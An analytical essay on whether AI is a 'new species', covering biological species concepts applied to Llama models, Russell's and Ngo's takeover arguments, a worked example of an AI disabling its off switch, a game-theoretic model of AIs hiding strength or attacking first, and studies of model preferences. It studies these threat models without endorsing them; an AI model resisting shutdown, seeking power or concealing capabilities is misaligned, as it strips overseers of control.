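Calling AI a new species is a stronger claim than saying that AI systems descend from one another, because a lineage need not be a species. A strain of influenza and a royal family are both lineages, but biologists call neither one a species. Taken literally, the phrase means that some AI systems form the kind of group that biologists recognise as a species. As an analogy, it means that people and AI may come to relate to each other as two species do, perhaps with people as the weaker one. The analogy could be sound even if the literal claim is false, and most people who use the phrase in public rely on the analogy.

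### Who uses the term

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has used the species metaphor both to welcome AI and to warn about it. In his 2024 TED talk, *AI is turning into something totally new*, he called what developers were creating "a new digital species", a metaphor he told the audience not to take too literally. He also described the systems as future companions.

By August 2025 Suleyman was asking developers not to build anything that resembled an independent being. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an essay in which Suleyman says AI should not be "a digital person" and should avoid traits such as shame, jealousy and a desire to compete.

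In September 2026, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told the BBC's *Today* programme that companies should not design AI systems to set their own goals and acquire money or assets, saying this would amount to "seeding a new silicon species" (TechRadar, *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*, 2026). In a longer version of the quotation, he adds that the species would compete with people for resources "no matter how much it cares about humanity and loves us" (Hunt, *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*, 2026). In an essay that week, he had also criticised Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for giving Claude human-like qualities. The essay describes AI systems as having no consciousness, emotions or internal motivations, according to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival 'silicon species'* (2026).

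Suleyman thinks today's AI systems want nothing, but that companies could build systems that pursue goals and own property, so he can deny that AI has motives now and still fear it as a future competitor. In this usage, being a species doesn't depend on ancestry. A single agent with a bank account might qualify, even though a million closely supervised models would not. Apart from the idea of competing for resources, this usage is much closer to the rival-agent description than to biology.

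Suleyman is partly right that affection would not prevent competition. Many people love wild animals, but people still turn forest into farmland because they also want food and income. AI systems that cared about people among many other things might behave the same way. But a system that cared about people more than anything else could leave them the resources they needed, so Suleyman's "no matter how much" goes too far.

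Josh Engels also warned on X that month that the risks from advanced AI had become too high. He had just left Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team. AGI means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports that he thinks AI could do enormous damage in the next five years. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), says he joined METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. His concern had grown after recent incidents in which AI systems colluded with one another, broke into companies, hid what they were doing and manipulated people. He worried less about the damage in any one case than about what the incidents implied for the reliability of increasingly autonomous systems. These incidents are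 evidence of how AI systems behave, and they would be just as worrying if the systems had nothing in common with a species.

The biologist William Haseltine titled his September 2026 essay in the magazine *Noema* "A New Form of Life", but being a form of life is different from being a species. A mule is alive but belongs to no species of its own, and virologists name species of virus although many biologists doubt that viruses are alive. *Will AI Be Alive?*, published in *The New Atlantis*, also draws on Aristotle to argue that intelligent robots would be an artificial form of life "in a partial but real sense", and that people should act as their stewards, rather than as their masters or slaves.

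The case for calling AI a new species depends heavily on the definition of life. NASA has long used "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", which excludes software because it isn't chemical. Without the word "chemical", the definition would still exclude present AI systems because they aren't self-sustaining, since people build and power the computers that run them. A robot that repaired itself and found its own energy would come closer to meeting it.

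### What biologists mean by a species

Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species. The most familiar is the biological species concept, which Ernst Mayr set out in 1942. It defines a species as a group of populations that can breed with one another in nature but not, as a rule, with outsiders. Horses and donkeys belong to different species because their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile. The definition does not work for organisms that reproduce asexually, such as bacteria.

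In a common version of the phylogenetic concept, a species is the smallest group of organisms that share a line of ancestry and differ from all other groups in some inherited feature. This definition includes organisms that reproduce asexually, but it can split a familiar species into many, because a small difference is enough if every member of a group has it.

Leigh Van Valen proposed the ecological species concept in 1976, partly to account for oaks. Different kinds of oak often interbreed but remain distinct because each is suited to different conditions. Van Valen therefore defined a species as a lineage that has its own niche, or way of living, and evolves separately from other lineages.

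Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued in the 1970s that a species is a historical individual, much like a nation, with a beginning, a history and eventually an end. Each tiger is part of its species, much as a cell is part of a tiger. Gold, by contrast, is a kind of thing, and any atom with 79 protons is gold wherever it came from. On this view, an animal is a tiger because it was born into the tiger lineage, so a perfect lookalike that evolved on another planet would not be a tiger.

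### The definitions applied to Llama

Meta published the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024 as open weights, in sizes of about 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The family is old by AI standards, but its ancestry is well documented. Meta trained the three sizes separately, using the same basic design and much the same data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on hundreds of thousands of examples produced largely with its own model, R1, which has no Llama ancestor. The result has Llama's structure and slightly altered Llama weights, but it reasons at length before answering, as R1 does.

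If merging counts as breeding, the biological concept puts the 8-billion model and its fine-tuned descendants, including DeepSeek's version, in one species. The 70-billion model belongs to another, because most of its weights have no counterparts in the smaller model to be averaged with. By this test, the three sizes of model that Meta released on the same day are separate species. However, Llama models spread by copying and don't need to merge, so the concept fits them about as badly as it fits bacteria that occasionally swap genes.

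The boundary between species could also move without any change in the models. In 2022 Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa took separately trained image-recognition networks and reordered the units inside one to match another. Reordering does not change what a network computes, but in some cases it let them average the two networks with almost no loss in performance. If someone found a way to do this with large language models of the same structure, two models that had counted as separate species would count as one.

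The phylogenetic concept also separates the three sizes, because none of them inherited its original weights from another. Any fine-tuned version with a distinctive feature could also count as a species once it had descendants with the same feature, and some hobbyists can produce such a version in an afternoon. Merging joins branches that had separated, so the family tree becomes a network. Distillation also complicates the tree by passing traits between unrelated models. For example, DeepSeek's version of Llama belongs with Llama if models are grouped by weights, but with R1 if they are grouped by reasoning habits.

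The ecological concept divides the models differently because it considers their niches. At two bytes per weight, the 8-billion-parameter Llama takes up 16 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. The largest Llama takes up 810 gigabytes and needs a specialised server, so the two suit different users. The small Llama competes more directly with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Van Valen's definition still treats these two competitors as separate species, like red and grey squirrels living in the same woods, because it requires a single lineage as well as a shared niche.

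Identical copies create the opposite problem. One instance of the small Llama may tutor schoolchildren while another writes spam, though only their prompts differ. Ants are a partial parallel. A worker and a queen may have nearly the same genes but live very differently, and biologists place both in one species because they belong to the same breeding population. An ecological definition of AI species would need a similar rule. Otherwise, the same file could belong to a new species each time someone found a new use for it.

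| Pair of models | Can they merge by averaging? | Do they share ancestral weights? | Do they have the same niche? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact copies of the 8-billion Llama, one tutoring and one writing spam | Yes, but the child is identical to both | Yes | No |
| The 8-billion Llama and DeepSeek's version of it | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The 8-billion and 70-billion Llamas | No | No | Partly |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama and R1 | No | No, but one learned from the other's outputs | Partly |
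| The 8-billion Llama and the 7-billion Qwen | No | No | Largely |

Ghiselin and Hull's view is the one that best fits a model family. The small Llama began with a particular training run, and its copies and descendants are parts of the same historical thing, however much they differ. Only extinction fits awkwardly, because a model that nobody has run for years can return unchanged from a stored file. On their view, a bird that appeared after the last dodo died would not be a dodo, even if it were identical to one. Biologists would compare the file to a seed in a seed bank and say that the lineage had never ended.

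The same view counts against the claim that AI as a whole is a species. A chess engine, a spam filter and a Llama model have no common ancestor in their weights. They form a kind in the way that flying animals do, since birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately. A defender could limit the claim to language models, nearly all of which use a version of the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017, and many of which have learned from text by earlier models. Hull did treat lineages of scientific ideas as historical individuals, but being a historical individual in this sense is not enough to make something a species, because jazz is one too.

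Researchers could still name species of AI. Bacteria also clone themselves and exchange genes, yet microbiologists often use a working rule that puts two bacteria in the same species if their shared DNA is at least about 95% identical. Researchers could agree on a similar threshold for model weights. This would help them keep records, but it would not show which models were dangerous, since the smallpox virus and harmless mosses both have species names.

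### The gorilla problem

The analogy concerns danger. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Russell asks how gorillas might feel about that now. They are far stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide.

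Hardly anyone wants gorillas to die out, yet both gorilla species are critically endangered, mainly because of hunting, disease and the loss of forest. Mountain gorillas have recovered to a little over a thousand, largely because people chose to protect them. Gorillas therefore depend on what people decide to do. If AI systems became much more capable than people, people might depend just as much on what the systems did.

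In *Which AI Risks Matter?*, Campanella (2024) stresses how small the original difference was. Gorillas and humans still share almost 98% of their genes, and the human line arose by chance. Campanella concludes that an intelligence able to push humanity aside is "as plausible as human evolution itself". This overstates the evidence. Human evolution shows that one kind of animal can come to dominate its relatives through intelligence, but we can infer little from a single case about how often this happens, and even less about what happens when the weaker party is building the stronger one.

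It is also unclear how much individual intelligence contributed to human dominance. A lone person without tools would probably lose a fight with a gorilla. People became powerful by living in large groups, dividing up work and passing on what they had learned. The analogy is therefore most convincing for large numbers of AI systems that work together. They would have an advantage over early humans, because a developer can copy a trained system in minutes, whereas a child takes years to learn what its parents know. But the copies might not cooperate, especially if they work for rival companies.

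### Ngo's "second species" argument

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) turned the comparison into an argument with explicit premises. Ngo worries that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" (Ngo's quotation marks) on Earth. Most of the argument does not depend on whether AI is a species.

| Premise | Could it be true of a single system? | What does the comparison between species add? |
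|---|---|---|
| People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves | Yes | An example of how much intelligence can matter |
| These systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals | Yes | Little, because human drives have a history that AI may lack |
| By default, their goals will conflict with what people want | Yes | Little, because nobody tried to give humans the goals of another ape |
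| They will gain control of humanity's future | Yes, but many cooperating copies would find it easier | The main precedent |

Ngo expects AI systems to have large-scale goals because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour, and some goals will grow in scope when a system applies them to new situations. Ngo thinks these goals are likely to conflict with human ones because human desires are complicated and developers have only crude tools for shaping a system's goals. Whether such systems would gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, what limits the systems work under and how well people cooperate. These reasons depend on superior capability and conflicting goals, and none of them refers to breeding, common descent or a niche.

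Ngo is most confident that people will build superhuman AI, less confident that misaligned systems would take control if the earlier premises are true, less confident still that goals will conflict, and least confident that the systems will have large-scale goals at all. Ngo doesn't give figures, but someone who gave these claims probabilities of, for example, 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the earlier premises were true, would put the whole argument at about 19%. That person would think the argument probably fails, but 19% would still be a very high chance of losing control of the future.

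Ngo also admits that the claims about goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism, but sees no clear way to avoid it. The main reason for expecting AI to transform the world is the example of human intelligence, which would have achieved little without what Ngo calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". This concession matters because LeCun objects that AI may be intelligent without being ambitious. Humans developed both traits together, so the history of apes can't show whether AI will have both.

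In the first essay of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, one more powerful than humans, and concludes that this is frightening. Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but finds it useful when there is time for only two sentences. The word "like" is the weak point, because AI could resemble a more powerful species in its abilities but not in its motives.

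### What difference design makes

People choose what AI systems learn from, test them before release and can retrain or withdraw them. Gorillas had no such influence over humans. This difference mainly affects the premises about AI systems' goals. It does little to weaken the claim that the gorilla comparison supports best, that very capable systems could take control if their goals conflicted with human ones.

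Carlsmith's version of the comparison already allows for design: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." If chimpanzees invented humans, kept those that fetched fruit and got rid of any that bit, they would probably end up with humans who fetched fruit and did not bite while a chimpanzee was watching. But if the humans proposed to clear part of the forest and plant crops, no chimpanzee could tell whether this was a good idea. Designers may fail to control plans they cannot understand, even if they can control the traits they know how to recognise.

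Russell thinks people can avoid ending up like the gorillas. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which remain uncertain what those preferences are. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he writes that he expects this uncertainty to make machines easier to control and more likely to defer to people.

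Suppose a machine calculates that an action has a 60% chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 units on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the machine first lets a person inspect the plan, and the person blocks it whenever it is harmful, the average rises to 6, so the machine has a reason to leave the off switch alone. If the person makes the wrong decision in a fraction *e* of cases, inspection is worth 6 − 10*e* units, which is still better than acting at once as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the machine put the chance of benefit at 100%, it would gain nothing from inspection.

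This shows that the right design could make the gorilla comparison misleading, but developers would have to build the uncertainty in and make it last. Developers mostly train language models on examples and feedback, then try to work out what the models have learned from how they behave. They have much more influence over the models than gorillas had over humans, but much less than an engineer who could write the objective directly into the machine.

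People design AI only in a limited sense, because a few companies make most of the important decisions. Someone who works for none of them has little more say in a model's goals than gorillas had in human evolution. The main difference is that people can, as voters, demand rules for companies.

People also have advance warning. Ngo borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. Even if people doubted the message, or thought the aliens might be friendly, they would be foolish not to prepare. People have more control over AI than they would over the aliens, since they can still decide what to build and when. But Ngo warns against using this to argue that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is far below 1%. Ngo thinks that if the chance were that low, there would probably be basic confusions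 in the argument to sort out first.

### Does the word mislead?

In *Darwin in the machine*, Selin Nugen (2025) studied how writers use evolutionary ideas in three fields: evolutionary computing, which improves programs through variation and selection; Artificial Life, which tries to reproduce features of living things in machines; and research on existential risk. Nugen objects that biological language "individuates" AI, presenting it as a separate and autonomous being, and that writers often detach evolutionary ideas from the scholarly debates around them. Nugen accepts that evolution can inspire AI research, but asks writers to consider the limits of the analogy and to work with specialists in other disciplines.

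Competition for resources illustrates a problem with calling AI a new species. If a data centre uses electricity that a nearby town wanted, a company bought that electricity to serve paying customers. Describing this as one species competing with another leaves out the company, which a regulator could fine. It also puts all AI systems on one side and all people on the other, when a company and its AI systems may be competing with another company and its AI systems.

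The reporting of Suleyman's warning supports Nugen. Suleyman was talking about what companies should not build. The summary of Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) keeps part of this point, saying that AI could become such a species "if given its own objectives and resources". But the headline of Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) presents AI as the creator of the species and doesn't mention the companies that would build it.

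A biologist might reply that a species doesn't have to be able to survive on its own. Maize can't scatter its own seeds and would soon die out without farmers, but it is still a species. This is correct, but few readers who see a headline about a silicon species will think of a species that depends on people.

A better reply is that autonomy is a matter of degree and may increase. If an agent earned its own money, rented its own servers and started its own copies, describing it only as a company's product would also mislead people, by understating its independence. Ngo and Carlsmith make conditional claims about such future systems, and the limited autonomy of present ones does not refute those claims. Writers can answer most of Nugen's criticism by stating which systems they mean, who pays to run them and who can shut them down. The word "species" then adds little about motives, but it is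 a useful reminder that there could be many such systems, so shutting down one might not be enough.

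## The case for treating AI systems as rival agents

An AI system can be a rival without having ancestors or descendants. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists three requirements, which do not include consciousness: goals that conflict with those of humans, the ability to reason strategically, and at least moderate power. Selection for selfish traits might produce such a system, but so might ordinary training or a badly worded instruction.

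### Why different goals may lead to the same behaviour

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to something else, and the claim is that agents with very different final goals would have many instrumental goals in common.

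Suppose a system's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible in a year. It expects to prove 100 if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off on the first day, so on average it expects 80. If it first disables the switch, and this takes as long as proving five theorems, it expects 95. A system that sells shoes could make the same calculation about its sales, and neither system needs to fear death or resent its operators to have a reason to disable the switch.

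This calculation depends on several assumptions. The system must care about the whole year, not just the current request. It must know about the switch and be able to disable it without much risk. If the operators had a 50% chance of noticing at once and shutting the system down for good, tampering would be worth only 47.5 theorems, and the system would do better to leave the switch alone. A weak system may therefore behave well for a reason that disappears as it becomes more capable. The system's goals must also give little weight to obeying its operators. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only "under certain assumptions", and Ngo's argument depends on similar ones.

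### Why each side might attack first

*From Conflict to Coexistence* notes that almost no formal game theory covers humans and AGI, and names Salib and Goldstein's model as an exception. The model has two players, "humans" and "AIs". This is a large simplification, but models of war often treat whole countries as single players. The AIs are moderately powerful, meaning that people can't reliably control them, but the AIs can't be sure of defeating humanity.

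Each player can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting an AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that might stop people from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

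Salib and Goldstein trace these incentives partly to the law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than one that shares 80%, so the owner will want to shut it down and replace it. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, and to see other people as opponents too, because the police and the government would take the owner's side. The owner gets most of the benefit of the shutdown, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Neither side can safely stop at a limited attack, since the other might recover and strike back.

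The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, a side that expected peace would have no reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce other games, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model shows how two rational sides could end up in a war that neither wanted, but not how likely this is.

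### Contracts as a way out

Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help in this model, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has little more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only within narrow limits. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people respect this right but still make the AIs work for them, and the two sides divide a total of 5,000. The AIs need more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans need more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Giving the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500 satisfies both, but no split would if the total were 4,000 or less. The AIs might also doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

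Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts would make both sides keep the agreement, property rights would let the system keep its payment, and the right to sue would deter people from extracting better terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to privacy, to improve themselves or to copy themselves freely, because any of these could suddenly change the balance of power.

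No court could enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because the winner of a war would control the courts. The proposal relies instead on trade becoming worth more than victory. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, while a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000 once and ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more from trade than it would have from a successful attack.

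This calculation values a payoff in the distant future as much as one today. Economists usually multiply a payoff by a discount factor, δ, for each round it is delayed, and δ is lower if a player is impatient or thinks the game may end. An endless series of 3s is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would, in general, just mean that more exchanges were needed. But a 0.1% chance per round that trade will end is enough to lower δ to 0.999. The endless series is then worth 3,000, and no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange were worth 300, a δ above 0.94 would do. Trade must therefore be very profitable compared with conquest, not just beneficial to both sides.

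Even then, each side would attack if it expected the other to. If all future trade is worth 5,500 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will trade too. If future trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

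The case also includes evidence from human conflicts. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. This supports the general idea that trade promotes peace, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

### When retaliation stops working

Retaliation can sometimes enforce an agreement when a court can't. Suppose a buyer and a seller have no enforceable contract. If both are honest, each gets R = 3. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets T = 5 and the victim gets S = 0. In a single exchange, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But if they expect to meet repeatedly, and each will cooperate until the other cheats and then never again, the loss of future cooperation can outweigh the gain from cheating once.

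Permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating now brings 5, followed by 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The general formula for this threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/4 here. If δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14. If δ is 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

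Now suppose both sides know that from round 10 the AI will be strong enough to take 5 every round and leave people nothing, whatever they do. In round 9, neither side can affect what the other will do later, so both cheat. Both can foresee this in round 8, so they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation fails from the start, long before the AI is that strong.

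An uncertain date is less damaging to cooperation. If the AI has a chance *q* in each round of escaping retaliation before the next, δ(1 − *q*) replaces δ in the formula. With a δ of 0.9, cooperation can survive if *q* is at most about 44%.

But people may also be able to attack before the AI becomes too strong. With a δ of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 to them if the AI will never escape retaliation, but only about 15.8 if it has a 10% chance of doing so in each round. If shutting the AI down for good were worth 20, the 10% risk would be enough to make them attack. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to hide its growing strength or to attack first. Scholars of international relations call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Salib and Goldstein believe that rights to trade avoid the trap because both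 sides gain from trade. Both sides gain in this example too, but people still attack because they expect the gains to end.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to trade, but they think AI systems could become very powerful and still have reason to, partly because war is wasteful. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, it could expect 76% from war and humans 4%. Both would still prefer some peace deals to war, but these deals would leave humans with between 4% and 24% of the total.

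The other reason is comparative advantage. An AI system that is better than people at everything may still pay them to maintain its servers if its own time is worth more on other work. This could keep trade going for a long time, but the pay might not cover anyone's food and rent.

### Does AI have goals?

All of this assumes that AI systems want something and keep wanting it from one round to the next. Boudry thinks the word "goal" is misleading here. In his view, AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the context, while evolved creatures have lasting drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self and an urge to survive. He writes that a language model will sit there "until the end of time" if nobody asks it anything.

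Eric Drexler makes a similar case in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He describes current systems as having "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence to tasks when someone assigns them. Like LeCun, he separates intelligence from ambition. Boudry quotes his point that developers increasingly build compound systems, in which dozens of models may start up for brief tasks and coordinate with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. Séb Krier, who works at Google, calls the opposing picture the "Sand God" view of AI. He questions whether superintelligence must arrive "as a unitary entity with drives of its own", though he doesn't deny that AI may become superintelligent.

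Krier was criticising *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group answers that even developers at the leading companies talk about AI systems' motivations, because doing so is "useful and predictive". It adds that its scenario contains many AI systems with different goals. Boudry objects that by "unitary" Krier meant that each system has coherent goals, not that there would be only one system.

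The two sides disagree less than they appear to. According to Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that AI has no wants of its own. They argue that people can still reason about an advanced system as if it did.

Instrumental convergence also depends little on where a goal came from. A model that waits for questions has no reason to avoid being switched off between them. But if a company tells an agent to increase sales over the next year, the agent has a long-term goal, and staying on would help achieve it. A reader of Boudry's essay made the related point that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so and can handle increasingly long tasks. Drexler's compound systems are a better answer to this worry, because a group of short-lived models might have no part that plans for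 the whole year. But if the models share a plan and a memory file, the system could still pursue the goal even if no single model lasts long.

The AI Futures Project's reply also needs qualifying, because the rival-agent description is useful only if a system's motives carry over from one situation to another. Saying that a chess engine wants to win is a good way to predict its moves, but it doesn't predict that the engine will resist being unplugged. A commenter in the Human Progress newsletter doubts that AI systems' motives carry over, pointing out that models which resist shutdown in one test comply in another when the wording changes.

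### Tests of whether models' preferences are coherent

Researchers can investigate this by asking models to make many choices and checking whether the choices are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a score, or utility, to each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce circles 25% of the time. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

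Some of the results resemble instrumental convergence. Larger models were more consistent in valuing some situations as steps towards others, and were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. But they also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force. In all these tests the models were only answering questions, so the results don't show that a model would resist retraining.

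The best-known result was that GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether this result came from forcing the model to choose. GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to choose, but consistently valued lives equally when it could pick a neutral answer. Forcing a choice can therefore make a very slight leaning look like a firm principle. This undermines the claim about lives more than the finding that the models' choices were orderly, though orderly choices that reflect only slight leanings may not affect much behaviour.

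*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were asked each question five times, they gave inconsistent answers to more than half the questions in a subjective task, predicting emoji, but were stable in mathematics. Emoji prediction is a weak test of values, and both models are now old.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a more demanding test. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so A's win rate should never fall as A gets better. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version series passed on average, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the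 better one about 97% of the time.

The test is strict, because one small dip in a series counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a dip in only about 8% of steps would produce a pass rate near 60%. The models' preferences mostly moved in the right direction, and the version of an outcome helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. "Incoherent" is therefore a rather harsh word for them. But when the models could reason before answering, they passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species, 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom, so a model may be predictable on some subjects and not on others.

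Test results also conflict on whether preferences become more coherent as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that they do. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest one, and reasoning helped all three sizes, raising the smallest model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. The models avoided tedious work and preferred what the study calls leisure, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) suggests a partial explanation for such differences. It found that models rank options fairly consistently but the strength of their preferences varies, which shows up mainly when two options are nearly equal. A test with many such pairs will make the same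 model look less coherent.

### Do preferences affect what models do?

A model could rank outcomes coherently without the ranking affecting its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised.

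Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Urging the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of them. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models did not ignore the sponsor altogether.

*Value Leakage* (2026) did find a link between preferences and effort. It told models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and measured how persistently they tried. Models tried harder for recipients they said they liked, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stated liking therefore accounts for about 18% to 38% of the variation in persistence. The two studies used different models and measured different things, and a model might write every essay equally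 well but give up sooner on paying a recipient it dislikes.

Current models therefore have preferences that are orderly enough to predict some of their behaviour, which is more than Boudry allows. But these tests show little sign of a lasting goal that organises everything a model does. Zhou and Ackerman's result also raises doubts about Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which works only if AI systems will do more in return for something they value. However, the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and funding a policy or saving animals differs from receiving computing time for a goal of their own.

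### Which part would be the rival?

In these tests, researchers question one running copy of a model at a time and attribute its answers to the model as a whole. Whether this is reasonable depends on what counts as the agent. Salib and Goldstein leave this question open, but suggest that the first AGI might be a single actor even if it had millions of copies, provided the copies had identical goals and could coordinate.

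Copies with the same weights can have different goals. If two companies use the same model to negotiate against each other, each copy tries to gain an advantage over the other. Even the goal "keep me running" would put copies in conflict if there were only enough computing power for one. Copies that all wanted the same outcome, such as the passage of a particular law, would find it much easier to work together.

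| Possible rival | How long does it last? | Would it act as one? | Could it make a lasting bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until someone deletes every copy | Only if the instances running them cooperate | Only through its instances |
| One instance | From seconds to days, or longer with saved memory | Usually | Only if it cares what happens after it stops |
| A persona | As long as training or prompts maintain it | Across many instances, unless users change it | Perhaps, if later instances honour its promises |
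| A company's whole deployment | Often years | Only if the company or a shared plan coordinates it | Yes, through the company |

The choice of unit affects whether retaliation works in the repeated game. Retaliation works only against a player that expects to be in the next round or cares about whoever will be. An instance that will stop at the end of a conversation may have a discount factor close to zero, in which case a threat to refuse future trade gives it no reason to be honest. The same threat might work if the instance identifies with its persona or its weights. Ajayi and colleagues also mention the view that a language model is a mixture of many possible characters. On that view, the character that makes a promise might not be the one that later has to keep it.

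What counts as an attack also depends on which unit is the rival. Closing one instance would be a minor event if the rival were the weights, but retraining the weights could destroy a persona even if every instance kept running. A court would need to know which of these could own a bank account, and whether ten thousand copies shared one account or had one each. If the rival were the company's whole deployment, the court's task would be easier, because companies can already own property and sign contracts. But the rival would then include the company's managers and engineers, so the conflict would no longer be simply between humans and AI.

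## Descriptions that deny a separate lineage: tools, institutions and human-AI composites

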